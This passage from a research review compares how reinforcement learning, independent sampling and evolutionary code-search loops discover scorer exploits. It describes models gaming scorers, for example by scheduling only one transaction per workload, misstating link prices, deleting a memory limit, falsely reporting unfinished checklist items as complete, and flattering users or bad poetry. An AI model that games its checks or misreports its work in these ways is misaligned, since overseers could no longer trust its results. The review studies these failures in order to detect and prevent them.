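| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

In the invented worlds, coverage barely changed for reinforcement learning and rose by 16 points for independent sampling. It should have dropped if the model relied on memories of particular institutions. The reason for the rise is unclear, but refusals can't explain it because independent sampling produced almost none in either version.

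Memory may still explain part of the historical results, because nobody moved the 32 historical systems to invented worlds. The planted loopholes followed ten well-known patterns, such as vague definitions and thresholds that people can just meet, so the model could have recognized a familiar kind of flaw in an unfamiliar setting. That knowledge should also help it with a flawed test suite.

The ranking of the methods changes from set to set. Reinforcement learning came first on the historical rules, a close second on the realistic institutions and third in the invented worlds, where independent sampling beat it by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues note that each planted system has one concentrated weakness, so finding it leaves little else to discover. Feedback should help more when a scorer has many separate flaws and the easy ones are fixed as the search goes on.

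Training on one set of rules also helped models find loopholes in others. A model trained on the historical systems had over 15 points higher coverage of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the planted systems. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of several saved versions, and this model was also trained on more systems. Still, the result suggests that feedback can teach a model something general about finding flaws.

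### 600 search runs and a schedule of three transactions

Results differ in program search because a loop there can copy its exploits freely. In their token study, Oved and colleagues ran three search methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Each method ran 40 times per task, with 200 proposals per run, for a total of 600 runs. For comparison, the same model, gpt-5-mini, wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone, without seeing earlier programs or scores.

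Each proposal in a loop used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. The usual comparison, with equal numbers of candidates, therefore gave the loops about six times as much computing. Oved and colleagues instead gave both methods the same number of tokens and calculated the expected best score for each.

With exploits removed, the loops' best scores were at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the lead was 23% to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues found something similar on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Random sampling from a language model matched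 AlphaEvolve on two of them, and matched or beat another search system, ShinkaEvolve, on eight.

These comparisons probably understate what long loops can do. The 8,000 samples used only about a fifth as many tokens as the loops' full logs, and the loops were still improving at that point. The loops' lead also depends on the model. It averaged 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks and 7% with gpt-5-mini on all five.

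Before the exploits were removed, AdaEvolve's best score on a task of scheduling database transactions was 5.06 times that of independent sampling. A program had to order three workloads of 100 transactions each so that they finished quickly, and its score was a million divided by one more than the total time. As in the scheduler example, no check required the schedule to be complete. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. Its total time was 46, for a score of 21,277, while the best complete schedule took 227 and scored 4,386.

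With incomplete schedules removed, AdaEvolve led by 2%. AdaEvolve produced two of the three exploits that won runs on this task. The third was apparently a milder exploit from OpenEvolve. It dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973.

Amplification was strong once an exploit appeared. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all the same exploit.

It is harder to tell whether the loops found the flaw sooner, because Oved and colleagues checked the independent samples with the same code but didn't publish how many were exploits. AdaEvolve's 5.06-fold lead implies that the best independent sample scored about 4,200. A sample that scheduled only three transactions would have erased this lead, so probably none of the samples did this, unless the researchers filtered out such samples before calculating the lead.

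The loop found three winning exploits in 24,000 proposals, or about one per 8,000. If independent samples had the same rate, 8,000 of them would contain no exploit 37% of the time, so finding none is compatible with equal rates per candidate. Each independent sample uses far fewer tokens than a loop proposal, so equal rates per candidate would make independent sampling much faster by tokens.

The exploits also appeared early. In their other study of these runs, Oved and colleagues found that AdaEvolve's expected score on this task peaked after 40 of the 200 proposals, so both of its exploits must have existed by then. If an exploit were equally likely to appear at any point in a run, both would appear in the first fifth only one time in 25. Two cases are weak evidence, but we see no sign in them that many rounds of feedback were needed. If the pattern holds, 200 runs of 40 proposals would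 expose this kind of flaw more often than 40 runs of 200.

On the other tasks, exploits depended heavily on the scorer. In 22 of 120 runs on PRISM, which assigns requests to language-model servers, the best program answered only 2% of requests. A check then removed these programs. On Cloudcast, which plans data transfers between cloud regions, the simulator calculated costs from link prices that the program submitted, and two of the 113 winners that could be rerun misstated those prices. The two mathematical tasks had no exploits in 240 runs, because their scorers checked the whole answer.

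Changing the model did not eliminate exploits either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no winning exploit on the transaction task, but three of its Cloudcast winners misstated the price.

### Feedback when honest work earns nothing

The clearest evidence that feedback speeds up discovery comes from an older study, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024). In it, OpenAI models received a checklist for an expensive training experiment that was already running. Some items assigned to the model were unfinished, and it was too late to complete them. An honest report earned a reward of −1, and a false claim that everything was complete earned 1.

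After a failed attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote down how it could do better, and tried again in the same conversation. In the harder version of the task, gpt-4o-mini never succeeded in 10,240 single attempts. With feedback, it succeeded in about ten of 512 conversations (2%). The success rates of three stronger models rose from around 1% or less to as much as 97%.

With feedback, gpt-4o-mini exploited the task about once in 500 attempts, assuming each conversation contained ten attempts, as in a related experiment. In single attempts without feedback, its rate was below one in 3,400, at 95% confidence. Feedback therefore made an exploit at least about seven times as likely per attempt, a gain of at least 2.7 bits. Amplification can't explain this, because each conversation ended at its first success.

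The task was unusually favourable to feedback, though. No honest answer could earn a high reward, so each low reward pushed the model away from honesty. In most program searches, honest programs score well enough that the model can build on them instead. Some of the false reports may also have been less deliberate than they look, since the models sometimes tried to help by finishing the remaining items. In another task, where the exploit was to rewrite the reward function, feedback alone never produced a successful exploit.

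The same researchers also used both methods to collect exploits as training data for gpt-4o-mini, with equal budgets of output tokens. The first task tempted the model to agree with a user's philosophical views, and the second to praise bad poetry. These are the numbers of exploits in three repetitions:

| Task | Output tokens per repetition | Single attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
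| Agreeing with the user | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Praising bad poetry | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |

On the first task, single attempts produced almost four times as many exploits as repeated rounds with feedback. The model readily agreed with users, so the tokens it spent on reflection could have gone to more attempts. On the second task, exploits were rarer and repeated rounds produced more of them, but by then the models being compared had been trained on different examples. For the same number of tokens, a familiar flaw may therefore appear sooner in independent draws, and a rarer one in repeated rounds.

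### When the judge has read the earlier drafts

A loop can also change the scorer. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one language model as both author and judge, starting from 23 college application essays by students. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and rated it, and the author rewrote it. Three human annotators rated every version.

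When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's ratings rose while the human ratings stalled and then fell in the last round. The gap between judge and human ratings was large when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suspect that shared context leads both roles to misread the rating criteria in the same way. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one essay at a time, gave the final essays ratings close to the human ones, so much of the inflation came from the judge having read the earlier drafts and its own comments on them. Rating every draft in a new conversation should remove that part of the inflation. The experiment had no independent sampling, so it doesn't show whether the loop found flaws faster. Unlike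 in program search, no single exploit spread from draft to draft.

GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and human ratings of its output were rising at the end. But GPT-4 was also the judge, so the scorer improved along with the author, and the result doesn't imply that stronger models exploit scorers less.

When the scorer stayed the same, stronger models usually exploited it more. In the checklist experiment, they needed fewer rounds and succeeded more often. Newer models also exploited the scorer more, as GPT-5.2-codex did on circle packing and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on Rajan's tasks. SocioHack is an exception, because reinforcement learning covered about 52% of the historical loopholes with either the 4-billion-parameter or the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

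### Which edits and which parents

Search systems differ in how much of a program the model may change. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three of these systems on ten problems in computer systems. They found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it made small edits within a marked block, but they give no rates.

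On the Prism task, a whole-file rewrite deleted the variable that held the limit on graphics-card memory. The new program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. Small edits would have left the model unable to change that limit. On Cloudcast, the model was only supposed to improve the function that finds routes, but a rewrite left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

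Restricting edits mainly affects discovery, since the model can't exploit what it can't change. It doesn't help when the exploit fits inside the permitted code. For example, a scheduling function can return an incomplete list. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, a program balanced the load between processors by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it had to distribute, and the researchers had to add a check. The software also has to enforce the restriction, and in the cache experiment it didn't. Cheng and colleagues advise starting with small edits and allowing whole-file rewrites when the search needs more variety.

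Barring exploits from becoming parents is meant to stop them from spreading to later programs. AlphaEvolve's critique step looks for flaws before a run, whereas Ishibashi and colleagues had a second agent inspect every candidate after scoring. A program that this agent flagged could not become a parent, so the next flagged program had to come from one that had passed inspection. The agent still flagged 8% to 17% of candidates, and unless it missed many exploits, most of these were new discoveries rather than copies. At 8%, the median wait for a flagged program is about nine candidates.

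The filter did not visibly improve legitimate results. Without access to a database of earlier attempts, the larger model's best legitimate score was 2.63599 both with and without the filter. With access, the filtered runs did slightly worse, at 2.63110. The lack of improvement is surprising because unfiltered exploits scored over ten billion and should have dominated the choice of parents. The model may have solved the problem before that happened, since it reached the best human result after about a tenth of the token budget. On a harder problem, exploits could dominate early enough to prevent a legitimate solution. The filter also used tokens, which reduced the average number of candidates from 452 to 338 in the runs without the database.

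The checking agent flagged 16.6% of candidates as exploits when the proposing agents could look up earlier attempts in the database, and 7.8% when they couldn't. Each figure is an average of only two runs. If the difference is real, information about earlier rounds can lead agents to produce more exploits even when no exploit can become a parent.

More feedback doesn't always help a search for legitimate solutions either. On a task of reducing cloud costs, Cheng and colleagues varied how much detail the model received. It cut costs by 7.7% when given only the overall cost, by 13.0% when also given the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when given a full breakdown. They attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting. When a loop reuses its test problems, luck can also inflate the winning score.

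In SocioHack, larger penalties for bad outcomes delayed the first exploit, but the model could still find most historical loopholes even when penalties were 20 times their original size. Sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, had a clearer effect. In three rule systems, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%, and raising it to 1.5 increased the share to 80%.
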